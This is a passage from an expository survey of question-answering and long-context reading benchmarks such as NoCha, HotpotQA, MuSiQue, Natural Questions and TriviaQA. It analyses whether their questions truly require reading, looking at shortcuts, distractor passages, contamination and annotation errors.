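A model reads the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%, and calling every claim true scores 0% instead of 50%.

GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of pairs right, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%. The models with openly available weights all scored below 25%. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels in a sample, but that figure is for single claims. If errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, the readers would get about 95% of pairs right, and GPT-4o would get about 75% of single claims right.

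These scores date from 2024, the models are now several generations old, and the books are no longer new either. A model trained in 2026 may have seen reviews of them, if not the texts. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the items private and plan to add new books. Changing the names in older novels would be cheaper, but it may not stop a model from recognising them. GPT-4 Turbo recognised novels whose names had been changed for another benchmark, and could tell which names were different.

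### Research papers and an argument about memory

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from OpenReview, a website that publishes reviewers' comments on conference papers and the authors' replies. Language models turned these exchanges into questions and gold answers, and annotators checked the test items against the final papers. One question is what happens if the creators of an animation system leave out its first training stage. The answer is that watermarks from the training data appear in the animations.

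The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 papers from 2024. Chen and colleagues reserved the newest papers for testing to reduce overlap with training data. But most of the models they tested date from 2025, and they concede that some of the papers may have been in the training data. This is more likely because they mainly chose papers with at least 50 citations, which other papers and websites tend to discuss.

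They still argue that memory is not the main reason for the scores. If it were, newer models should always do better, and they don't. The table shows an older and a newer model from each of five developers. The score, from 0 to 100, combines correctness and completeness as judged by language models.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 68.2 | GPT-5.2: 65.4 | −2.8 |
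| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 58.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 64.6 | +6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 60.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 61.5 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 56.3 | V3.2: 56.9 | +0.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5: 59.2 | GLM-4.7: 53.0 | −6.2 |

The argument fails because a newer model has an advantage in memory only if it has seen papers that the older one has not. If both models being compared had seen the 2024 papers in training, memory would not favor the newer one. Higher scores for newer models would not prove that memory helped them either, since they could also score higher because they read better.

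Other differences between the models affect the scores too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers almost twice as long as Claude Sonnet 4's, and a longer answer can more easily cover everything in the gold answer. GPT-5 was one of the two judges that Chen and colleagues selected, so it may have favoured its own answers over GPT-5.2's.

Chen and colleagues also argue, more plausibly, that recalling isolated facts is not enough to answer their questions. Many of the questions are about why a method works or how results compare. But a model that remembers a much-discussed paper well could answer some of these without reading it again. One could test this by asking the same questions without the papers, or by comparing each model's scores on papers from before and after its training data ends.

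### When a long passage is harder

A long passage is not necessarily hard. If the answer depends on a single sentence and the question repeats that sentence's words, a simple search will find it whether the passage is a paragraph or a book.

Developers have often tested long inputs by hiding an unrelated sentence in a long text and asking about it. GPT-4 Turbo found such sentences 100% of the time in texts of 128,000 tokens, but scored only 40.2% on NoCha. Karpinska and colleagues had readers judge how much of a book is needed to check each of NoCha's pairs of claims. In a sample of 121 pairs, one or two sentences were enough for 12.4%, a longer continuous passage was enough for 39.7%, and the other 47.9% required the whole book. The models averaged 41.6% on pairs that require the whole book and 59.8% on pairs that depend on one or two sentences, though the second figure is based on only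 about 15 pairs. QuALITY's questions are also about long texts, but extracted paragraphs seem to be enough to answer most of them.

GPT-4o did worse with excerpts than with whole books, which supports the readers' judgement. A standard search program, BM25, ranked the excerpts by the words they shared with each claim. With the top five excerpts, GPT-4o scored 28.9%, little better than chance. With the top 50 it scored 51.0%, and on almost the same pairs it scored 58.2% with the full text. Either most pairs need more than a few excerpts, or BM25 missed the relevant ones because the claims use different words from the book.

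NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark whose name stands for "no literal matching", removes these shared words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A search for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. NoLiMa places its sentences at 26 positions in texts of more than 60,000 tokens, assembled from pieces of books. Memory of those books doesn't help, but the model does need general knowledge, so a wrong answer could mean that it missed the sentence or didn't know where the opera house is.

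*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to separate these possibilities, using texts of 10,000 to a million characters. The model must cite the sentence that supports its answer, which shows whether it found the right one. Some versions add a second sentence that either agrees with common knowledge or contradicts it, as the edited passages of Longpre and colleagues do.

A long passage may also hurt a model's performance even when the model can find the relevant sentence, as the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) states. A wrong answer about a long passage is therefore stronger evidence of poor reading if the model also answers incorrectly when given only the relevant lines.

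## Questions meant to require several passages

Yang, Qi and colleagues, who built one of the benchmarks in this section, give the example of a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. One article names him as Thom Yorke and another gives his date of birth, so a reader who has never heard of him needs both. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the reader has to hop from one text to the next.

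Multi-hop benchmarks allow an unusually direct test of whether their questions require the intended reading. Their builders record which passages a reader is supposed to combine, so anyone can remove one and see whether a model still finds the answer.

### Following links and pairing paragraphs

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built WikiHop from Wikidata, a database that stores facts in three parts, such as "Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India". A program turned each fact into an item:

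1. Delete the last part, so that the query asks for the country of the gardens.
2. Drop the query if the Wikipedia article on the gardens states the answer.
3. Start from the first paragraph of that article and follow links to other first paragraphs, up to three in a chain, looking for names of countries.
4. Keep the paragraphs visited as the passages and the countries found as the options.

The paragraph on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The one on Mumbai mentions India, and the one on the sea also mentions Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. An average item has about 14 paragraphs and 20 options.

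In the first version of WikiHop, some passages usually appeared with the same answer. If the paragraph on London was among the passages, for example, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the query. A program that used only these pairings of passage and answer scored 74.6%. Welbl and colleagues discarded the items with the most common pairings, which lowered the program's score to 36.7% but left only 44,000 of the 528,000 training items.

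Crowdworkers also judged whether the answers required several documents. They found one document sufficient for 44.1% of the items whose answer followed from the texts or seemed likely. One such item is about the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The first document describes him as a Polish footballer, so the second, which places his birthplace in Poland, is unnecessary. The program presumably kept this item because "Polish" and "Poland" are different words.

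Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, instead showed crowdworkers the first paragraphs of two linked Wikipedia articles and had them write a question that needed both. About 80% of the questions are of this "bridge" type, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), and the rest compare two similar things. Some comparison questions, such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", can be answered from only one of the two articles, so Yang and colleagues also collected yes/no questions, such as whether the two bands are from the same country.

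In the usual version of HotpotQA, a model gets the two supporting paragraphs mixed with eight distractor paragraphs that a search program chose because they share words with the question. The development and test sets contain only questions that Yang and colleagues' model could not answer with confidence. They judged that 6 of 100 sampled questions could be answered from only one of the two supporting paragraphs.

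### The only animal in ten paragraphs

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve that the reserve protects bonobos, and then from a paragraph on the bonobo that it was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee.

The search program retrieved paragraphs that resemble the question, mostly about small islands and nature reserves in French-speaking places. One mentions goats, but only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal. A reader looking for an animal's former name can therefore find "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee" without reading the paragraph on Lomako.

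*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain why a model that never combines paragraphs can do well. The paper's version of BERT reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph where that probability is lowest.

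This model scored an F1 of 67.1, about nine points more than Yang and colleagues' original model, which received all ten paragraphs. The best system on the leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.8. Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, so the bonobo question would become "What is the former name". The single-paragraph model still scored 52.1.

People can also answer many bridge questions without seeing both supporting paragraphs. Graduate students answered 200 of these questions with an F1 of 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. Another group, who did not see the first of the two supporting paragraphs, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them.

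| What is enough to answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught (several universities appear) | 27% |
| One, because the distractor passages are weak | The government post of the woman who played a certain film role (only one actress held such a post) | 35% |
| One, because part of the question identifies the answer | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as a father of shipbuilding | 26% |
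| One, because the question has a single step | The release date of an album by Poison | 8% |
| Nothing: the gold answer is wrong or ambiguous | | 4% |

By this count, one paragraph is enough to answer 69% of bridge questions, far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues estimated for all questions. The gap is probably largely because the two groups counted different things. The bonobo paragraph does not prove that Lomako protects bonobos, so a careful reader would also want the other paragraph. But the right name earns full marks on the benchmark, regardless of how the reader chose it.

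Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. On those that need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the single-paragraph model scored 54.5, close to the score expected from guessing between two answers.

### The same questions with options and with spans

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tests a model that scores each sentence without seeing the others and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. The model picked a correct sentence for 66.1% of WikiHop items and 57.2% of HotpotQA items, compared with about 6% for a random pick. It reached 88.0% on SQuAD, where most questions need only one sentence.

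One HotpotQA question asks in what city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The reader is supposed to learn first that the family runs the Oberoi Group. But another sentence describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", and it shares so many words with the question that the first step is unnecessary. (Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these percentages are not directly comparable to F1 scores.)

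Chen and Durrett also trained a model given only the query and the options. It scored 59.7% on WikiHop, while three published systems that used the passages scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%. For example, one query asks for a man's employer, and only one of the options, a university, is an organisation.

To find out how much of this came from the options, they converted each dataset to the other's format. They gave each HotpotQA question ten options, made up of the gold answer and nine random names from the passages, and they removed WikiHop's options to make it a span task. They tested two models that read the passages, BiDAF++ (an extended BiDAF) and a memory network (which goes over the text several times).

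| Model | HotpotQA, options (accuracy) | HotpotQA, spans (F1) | WikiHop, options (accuracy) | WikiHop, spans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 68.0 | | 59.7 | |
| Memory network | 68.8 | 26.1 | 61.8 | 19.2 |
| BiDAF++ | 70.0 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 46.1 |

The two reading models looked equally good on multiple-choice questions, where reading the passages added at most about two points. This format hid a large difference between them, since BiDAF++ scored about 30 points higher than the other model on HotpotQA when the answers were spans. BiDAF++ even did better on multiple-choice HotpotQA after training on spans (76.0) than after training on options, probably because it could not learn to rely on the options.

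Random names make poor distractors, so a well-made multiple-choice version would be harder than the 68.0 suggests. Adding more random names lowered all the scores, but the model without passages still scored close to the others. The span format does not guarantee multi-hop reading either, because BiDAF++ may just have been good at finding sentences like the one about Delhi.

### Choosing harder distractor passages

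If weak distractor passages are the problem, better ones should help. For each question, Min and colleagues took the 50 most similar paragraphs and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. With these as distractors, the model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after training on questions with distractors chosen the same way.

Restricting the candidates to the same type of subject as the supporting paragraphs, such as people, lowered the score further, to 40.7, but training brought it back to 58.4. Much of the original drop therefore came from passages picked to fool one particular model, rather than from the questions now requiring two paragraphs.

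Adding much more text didn't eliminate the shortcut either. The model still scored 53.1 when given 500 paragraphs from a search of Wikipedia plus the two supporting ones. When the supporting paragraphs weren't added, it scored 39.1, mainly because the search often missed them. For example, the bonobo paragraph is hard to find by searching for a question that never mentions bonobos.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) estimates how much of a model's score depends on seeing both supporting paragraphs together. The model answers each question twice, with a different supporting paragraph removed each time. If the more confident answer is right, the model did not need both paragraphs at once. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting what it could earn this way. A much simpler, older network had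 about as many points left, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from doing better without seeing the paragraphs together.

This method can be unfair to a model that already knows some of the relevant facts. One of the questions concerns a country that became independent when the Cold War started. A model that remembers that the Cold War started in 1947 may need only the paragraph on India, even though it still connects the two facts.

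To address this, they added copies of each question with a supporting paragraph missing. A model had to recognise these copies as unanswerable to get any credit. With this change, an XLNet model trained to answer without combining paragraphs scored 40.7, down from 59.8.

### MuSiQue: chaining single questions

The same group then built a dataset from scratch. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) begins by comparing two ways to answer a question with k steps. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets all k right with probability p^k. A model that skips to the last step and guesses the answer succeeds with probability r, however many steps come before. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, working through every step succeeds 64% of the time on two-step questions but only 41% on four-step ones, where the shortcut's 50% is better. Adding steps therefore favors the shortcut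 unless the builder also lowers r.

MuSiQue combines single-step questions from SQuAD and four other datasets, linking those where the answer to one appears in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Before accepting a link between two questions, they hid the name in the second question and had trained models try to answer it ("Who succeeded ___?") from a set of paragraphs. They rejected the link if the models could usually answer without the name. Only 26.5% of second questions passed this test. A HotpotQA question about the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* would have failed, because its paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find him without knowing who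 wrote the book.

Trivedi and colleagues also kept any single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph from appearing in both the training and test sets. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors are paragraphs that support other questions. Crowdworkers wrote the final wording of 24,814 questions with two to four steps.

A model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The next table shows how the scores of this model and one that read all the paragraphs changed when Trivedi and colleagues undid one design choice at a time.

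| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph (F1) | All paragraphs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Distractor passages from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| No filter on links | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, reading all the paragraphs raised the score by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.3 in the released version. The split mattered even more. With a random split, a model that saw the paragraphs but no question scored 69.5, so it must have been learning which answers tend to come up, which has little to do with the number of steps in a question.

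MuSiQue's filter used models similar to those in the table, so their low scores partly reflect how the dataset was made. But an older type of network scored only 13.6, so the questions are also hard for models unlike those used in the filter. People scored 78.0, and the best system scored 49.8.

That system worked through the steps one by one, and its score fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones. The model that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. The calculation predicts this flat score for a model that skips to the last step, so MuSiQue probably still allows some shortcuts.

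A stricter version pairs each question with an unanswerable copy and gives credit only if the model labels both correctly. The one-paragraph model's score dropped to 2.3. A low score was almost inevitable, because a model that sees only one paragraph can't tell whether another is missing.

### Language models and false trails

HotpotQA and MuSiQue are still standard tests, and *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses both alongside a newer set with up to 15 steps. But the models now being tested make different mistakes from earlier ones. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave Llama 2 13B a few solved examples but no training on HotpotQA. It scored 44.2 with the linking paragraph removed, compared with 68.7 on a set of intact questions. It may have used the old shortcuts or remembered facts from Wikipedia, but the experiment doesn't distinguish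 between the two.

The distractor passages in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) copied the question's wording and badly hurt a leading model trained on HotpotQA. They did not lower the scores of three language models, so Bhuiya and colleagues wrote pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of facts. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. The real paragraphs lead from *Spy Hunter* to Adam Dawes. The false ones describe a 1983 game by Atari and its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields, and GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

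GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 on such questions, and GPT-4 lost 14 points when there were four false paragraphs. These errors differ from those of the single-paragraph BERT. GPT-4 seems to have connected two paragraphs, as the question required, but overlooked the developer's name.

*REALHOP* (2026) rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with added text that points to competing answers. When it removed a supporting paragraph, only 5.7–6.2% of correct answers remained correct, compared with 89.7–93.0% when it removed a similar amount of background text. These results are far closer than HotpotQA's to what a multi-hop benchmark should show. The added text may account for part of the drop, though, because a wrong answer can look like the best one available once the supporting paragraph is gone.

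### More documents at the same length

Distractor passages also make the input longer, so a lower score could come from the length alone. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of distractors from that of length. They took 2,417 MuSiQue questions with 20 paragraphs each and reduced the number of paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally just the two to four supporting ones. Each time, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages, which kept the total length the same and the supporting facts in about the same places.

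Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally did 5–10% better with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in their smaller versions. Qwen2 did about equally well with any number of documents. Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a difficulty separate from length.

MuSiQue's distractor passages come from a search for text similar to the question, but the neighbouring text that replaced them in Levy and colleagues' experiment did not have to resemble it. Fewer documents therefore also meant fewer tempting wrong answers. When the researchers used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors instead, the large models did better as the number of documents rose. The distractors' similarity to the question probably matters more than their number.

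Without any documents, the models scored between 0.01 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not memorised the answers. But a model that declined to answer because it had no documents would also score zero, even if it knew the answer.

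## Who wrote the question, and what they had read

The crowdworkers who wrote HotpotQA's questions had the two supporting paragraphs in front of them and knew the answers, while a person typing a question into a search engine has neither a paragraph nor an answer. Rogers and colleagues consider this the most fundamental distinction among question datasets. They call a question "probing" if its writer knew the answer and wanted to test someone, and "information-seeking" if the writer wanted to find out the answer.

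Information-seeking questions usually come without a passage and almost never with options. They are often vague or assume something that may be false. They also tend to need less complicated reasoning, because people don't ask complicated questions that they don't expect a search engine to handle. Probing questions are artificial in a different way, since anyone who had the passage and wanted a fact from it would look it up there. But their writers can test a skill that search queries seldom require, such as the subtraction in DROP.

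Readers often cannot tell a question's type from its wording. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" sounds like something a college applicant would ask, but it comes from SQuAD. A question's purpose can also change when it is reused. Annotators for TopiOCQA, a set of conversations, were given questions that people had once typed into Google, but the annotators did not need the answers. Once a search query is paired with a single document that probably answers it, the model's task is much the same as with a probing question.

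What the question writers had read is easier to establish than what they wanted, and it affects the questions more directly. SQuAD's workers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph and borrowed its words. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) examined 100 SQuAD questions and found that for 57 of them, the passage states the answer in nearly the same words as the question.

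### A headline and a few summary points

In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to keep question writers from borrowing the wording of a CNN article by showing them only its headline and summary points. The writers wrote up to three questions about what the article might say, and the researchers rejected questions that copied much of the summary. Other workers then read the whole article and highlighted an answer or reported that there was none. When these workers disagreed, a third group chose among their answers. The dataset has 119,633 questions on 12,744 articles.

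Trischler and colleagues measured lexical overlap, the words a question shares with the part of the passage that holds the answer. Their program, which picked a sentence by the words it shared with the question, found the answer sentence for 79.4% of SQuAD questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA questions. The larger number of sentences in news articles explains little of the difference, because the program still found the answer sentence for 71.0% of SQuAD questions when the researchers joined SQuAD paragraphs into texts of about 40 sentences.

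Hand-assigned labels show a smaller difference. In samples of 1,000 questions, matching words was enough to answer 32.7% in NewsQA and 39.8% in SQuAD, while 20.7% in NewsQA and 11.9% in SQuAD required combining several sentences. These labels describe only how a question relates to the text that answers it. A program must also reject every other sentence, which is probably harder in a news story where the same names keep coming up.

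Writers who can't see the article can't check whether it answers their questions. Workers agreed that 9.5% of the questions had no answer and couldn't agree on another 4.5%. One question was whose mother is moving to the White House. The article says that Barack Obama's mother-in-law will join the family there, but never mentions Michelle Obama, the answer.

Four people answered 1,000 questions from each dataset and scored an F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD and 69.4 on NewsQA. On the same questions, a neural network built by Trischler and colleagues scored 68.5 and 50.1. The gap between the datasets was 11 points for people and 18 for the model. If the same things lowered both scores on NewsQA, more than half of the model's gap came from difficulties that people also had, such as loosely defined answers.

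### Two accounts of the same film

NewsQA differs from SQuAD in both its articles and its questions, so comparing the two datasets can't separate the effects of each. In *DuoRC*, Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues (2018) kept the questions the same and changed only the passage. They collected two plot descriptions for each of 7,680 films, one from Wikipedia and one from the film website IMDb. Crowdworkers wrote questions and answers from the shorter description, usually Wikipedia's, and other workers answered the same questions from the longer one.

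One question about *Twelve Monkeys* is "Who gives Cole a handgun?" In Wikipedia's plot summary, Jose "gives Cole a handgun", while in IMDb's, Jose "hands him a revolver". A reader of the IMDb summary has to know that a revolver is a handgun and work out who "him" is.

BiDAF, the span-copying model, scored an F1 of 57.5 with the Wikipedia plots and 26.3 with the IMDb plots, on questions whose answers are spans. The IMDb plots are longer, averaging 926 words to Wikipedia's 580, but most of the gap remained when Saha and colleagues cut the IMDb plots to a similar length around the known answer.

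Part of the reason is that, for 37.8% of the questions, the answers from the two plots have no words in common. Asked where Cole leaves his message, one worker answered "At the airport" and another "on the phone". Asked what Dr. Railly confronts Cole with, the answer from the Wikipedia plot was evidence of his time travel. The answer from the IMDb plot was that the "Army of 12 Monkeys" poses a threat, which refers to a different scene.

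Training on such answers can lower a model's score. A model trained with the Wikipedia plots scored 36.8 on the IMDb version, compared with 27.6 for one trained on the IMDb version. Saha and colleagues believe that the IMDb version is harder to learn from because it is more demanding, but faulty training answers would have the same effect. With training held constant, changing the plot lowered the score by about 21 points (57.5 to 36.8), not 31. Without a human score on the IMDb version, it is hard to say how many of those 21 points a careful reader would also lose.

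### Questions typed into Google

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, started from queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short time. A set of rules picked out those that looked like questions, and Google had to return a Wikipedia page among its first five results. An annotator then took three steps, spending 80 seconds on average:

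1. Judge from the wording alone whether the question is good. Bad questions include ambiguous ones, requests for opinions and questions that rest on a clearly false assumption.
2. If it is good, read the Wikipedia page and select the first paragraph, table or list that contains everything needed to infer the answer. This is the long answer.
3. Within the long answer, select a short answer, usually a name or a few words, or mark it as "yes" or "no". Some questions have only a long answer.

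Annotators rejected 14% of the questions at the first step and found no long answer for another 37%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept these questions, which make up 51% of the dataset, because a real system also has to decide whether a page answers the question. They argue that this is a better test than SQuAD 2.0, where workers deliberately wrote unanswerable questions, many of which a model can spot without much reasoning.

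Five annotators work independently on each test question. A model has to return an answer if at least two of them found one, and any answer they gave counts as correct. The rule is necessary because people disagree a great deal. When 25 annotators answered "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", they gave eleven different correct short answers, ranging from "lungs" to a description of the valve and arteries. Five thought no short answer was adequate.

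Four experts also checked 139 long answers and judged 10% wrong and 31% correct but debatable. One debatable answer, to the question of who first saw Earth from space, is a paragraph stating that Yuri Gagarin was the first human in outer space. He was probably also the first to see Earth from there, but the paragraph doesn't say so.

A single annotator scored 57.5 F1 on short answers, while the pooled answers of 20 annotators scored 75.7. As on SQuAD, a model can therefore beat an individual person by learning what annotators usually select.

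Search users haven't seen the answer when they write their questions, yet lexical overlap is only moderately lower in Natural Questions than in SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues found that 42% of Natural Questions items have an answer stated almost in the question's own words, compared with 57% in SQuAD. They also trained BERT on 10,000 SQuAD questions and tested it on questions from both datasets, giving it only the paragraph with the answer. It scored an F1 of 82.7 on SQuAD and 68.2 on Natural Questions. Much of the full benchmark's difficulty probably comes from the length of the pages and the need to decide whether they contain an answer.

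### Questions with several right answers

Annotators were supposed to reject ambiguous questions at the first step, before they had seen the page, but many questions look clear until one starts to research them. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from a version of Natural Questions that has no fixed page. The workers found more than one answer for 47% of the training questions and over half of the development and test questions. Only one worker researched each training question, which may be why the training figure is lower.

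One question, about when the first Harry Potter film came out, has two possible answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Unclear events like this were the most common problem in a sample of 100 items (39%). In 23%, the person or thing was unclear. For example, a question about Clay Matthews's career has two answers because two American football players have that name.

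The finding that about half of the questions are ambiguous applies to a system that searches all of Wikipedia. The share is probably lower with a fixed page, since a page about one Clay Matthews settles which player the question means. But a page doesn't always help: the article on the Harry Potter film gives both dates. Some of the alternative readings are also rather unlikely, because most people who ask when a film came out want to know when they could have seen it.

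*Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, a 2026 paper on detecting ambiguous questions, separates ambiguity that depends on knowledge of the subject from ambiguity that is visible in the wording, as in "Who won?" The first step of Natural Questions can only catch the second kind.

### Curiosity on request

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) collected information-seeking questions in 11 languages for *TyDi QA*. They showed paid annotators the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for questions that the excerpt didn't answer and that the annotators wanted answered. The questions could be about a different topic, so someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. For each question, they then used Google's top Wikipedia result as the passage.

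Between 46% and 82% of the questions had no answer in their article, far more than in NewsQA, whose writers had at least seen a summary. Others were ambiguous in a way that a writer who knew the answer would have noticed. For example, "What is sugar made from?" could be about plants or chemistry. Writing the questions separately in each language also produced some that a dataset translated from English would be unlikely to include, such as a Bengali question about the taste of sapodilla, a tropical fruit.

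Clark and colleagues argue that benchmarks are harder when the question writers haven't seen the answers. They point out that by 2020 models had mostly solved SQuAD and CoQA, whose writers had seen the text, but not Natural Questions or QuAC, whose writers hadn't. This comparison is weak, because Natural Questions also has much longer passages and many questions without an answer. Lee and co-authors, whom they also cite, provide better evidence. They found in 2019 that simple keyword search does well on datasets whose writers saw the answer text, while more powerful search models outperform it on the others.

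### Quiz questions with passages found afterwards

Quiz writers know the answer but have no particular passage in mind. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,000 questions and answers from 14 quiz websites for *TriviaQA*. They searched the web for each question with Bing, added the Wikipedia pages for the people and things it mentions, and kept the documents that contain the answer. For most of these documents, nobody checked whether the text supports the answer.

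One question requires the name of the 1961 film inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that describes it as a 1961 war film and gives the director contains the answer but has nothing about the campaign, so a model can't learn from it why the answer is right.

In a sample that Joshi and colleagues checked, the Wikipedia documents supported the answer for 79.7% of the questions and the web documents for 75.4%. They report human performance as 79.7% too, and BiDAF's as 40%. The person they tested was told not to answer when the necessary facts were missing, so the human score mainly measures how often the documents support the answer. A model could beat it by already knowing the answers, which is quite likely with quiz questions about famous people and places.

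The questions share fewer words with the text that answers them than SQuAD's do. In 41% of the sampled Wikipedia items, the main link between the question and the answer sentence is a synonym. For example, the question may ask for the author of a novel when the answer sentence has "book by". In 40%, the information is spread over several sentences, more than three times SQuAD's share. But quiz questions often contain more clues than a reader needs. One asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah and founded Salt Lake City, but any text on the city's founding is enough to answer it.

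### Questions written to defeat a model

Bartolo and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. A worker read a paragraph from SQuAD, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. A model trained on SQuAD then answered the question. If its answer had an F1 above 40% against the highlighted one, it counted as correct and the worker tried again. Only questions the model got wrong entered the dataset.

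The researchers did this three times, using BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa as the model to beat, and collected 12,000 questions against each. The longest run of words a question shares with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the set written against BiDAF and 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa. The researchers also told workers to avoid the passage's words, so the model was not the only reason for the shorter overlap. Only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF had an answer stated nearly word for word.

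The table gives F1 scores for people and for new copies of the three models, trained on SQuAD from different random starting points.

| Reader | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

How hard such a set looks depends on the model tested, and the ranking of two models can depend on which one the questions were written against. RoBERTa beats BERT by almost eight points on the questions written against BERT, but loses to it by two on those written against RoBERTa.

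The scores may measure the weak points of one model rather than reading. Some of the difficulty clearly comes from the model the questions were written against. The original models scored below 6 on the questions written against them, while new copies scored between 21 and 36, so some questions relied on weaknesses specific to a single training run. The types of question also vary with the model. Comparisons make up 11% of a sample written against BiDAF, which is bad at them, but only 1% of the sample for BERT and 3% of the sample for RoBERTa.

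However, people also found the questions harder when they were written against stronger models, and training on one set improved scores on others. RoBERTa scored 39.9 on the questions written against it after training on 10,000 questions written against BiDAF, compared with 22.1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Questions that only exploited BiDAF's quirks would not have helped that much. The gain on real search queries was much smaller, from 62.8 to 66.9 on Natural Questions. So the workers found difficulties that several models share, but these seem to matter less for questions people ask of their own accord.

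Adversarial writing also lets workers' mistakes into the dataset. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is counted as wrong, and the faulty question is kept. Bartolo and colleagues had three other people answer each question. For 12.1% of the questions written against BiDAF, 14.6% against BERT and 17.4% against RoBERTa, none of the three matched the worker's answer. The share probably rose because stronger models answered more of the sound questions correctly, which kept those questions out of the dataset, while workers made mistakes at a steady rate. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of their attempts, BERT in 47.1% and RoBERTa in 44.0%. Multiplying the two percentages for each model gives about seven such questions per 100 attempts in all three cases.

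Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions from their development and test sets. Other benchmarks that keep only the questions a model gets wrong, as HotpotQA does for its test questions, run the same risk.

### Questions written by language models

Like SQuAD's workers, a language model that writes questions from a passage has the text available as it writes. It will therefore probably reuse the passage's words and ask about facts stated in one place, unless its instructions prevent this.

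The news questions in *OKBench* require the passage, but people who had read it found them easy, and matching words between question and passage might have been enough to answer them. Models can also introduce errors, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it wrote extra answer options for MMLU-Pro.

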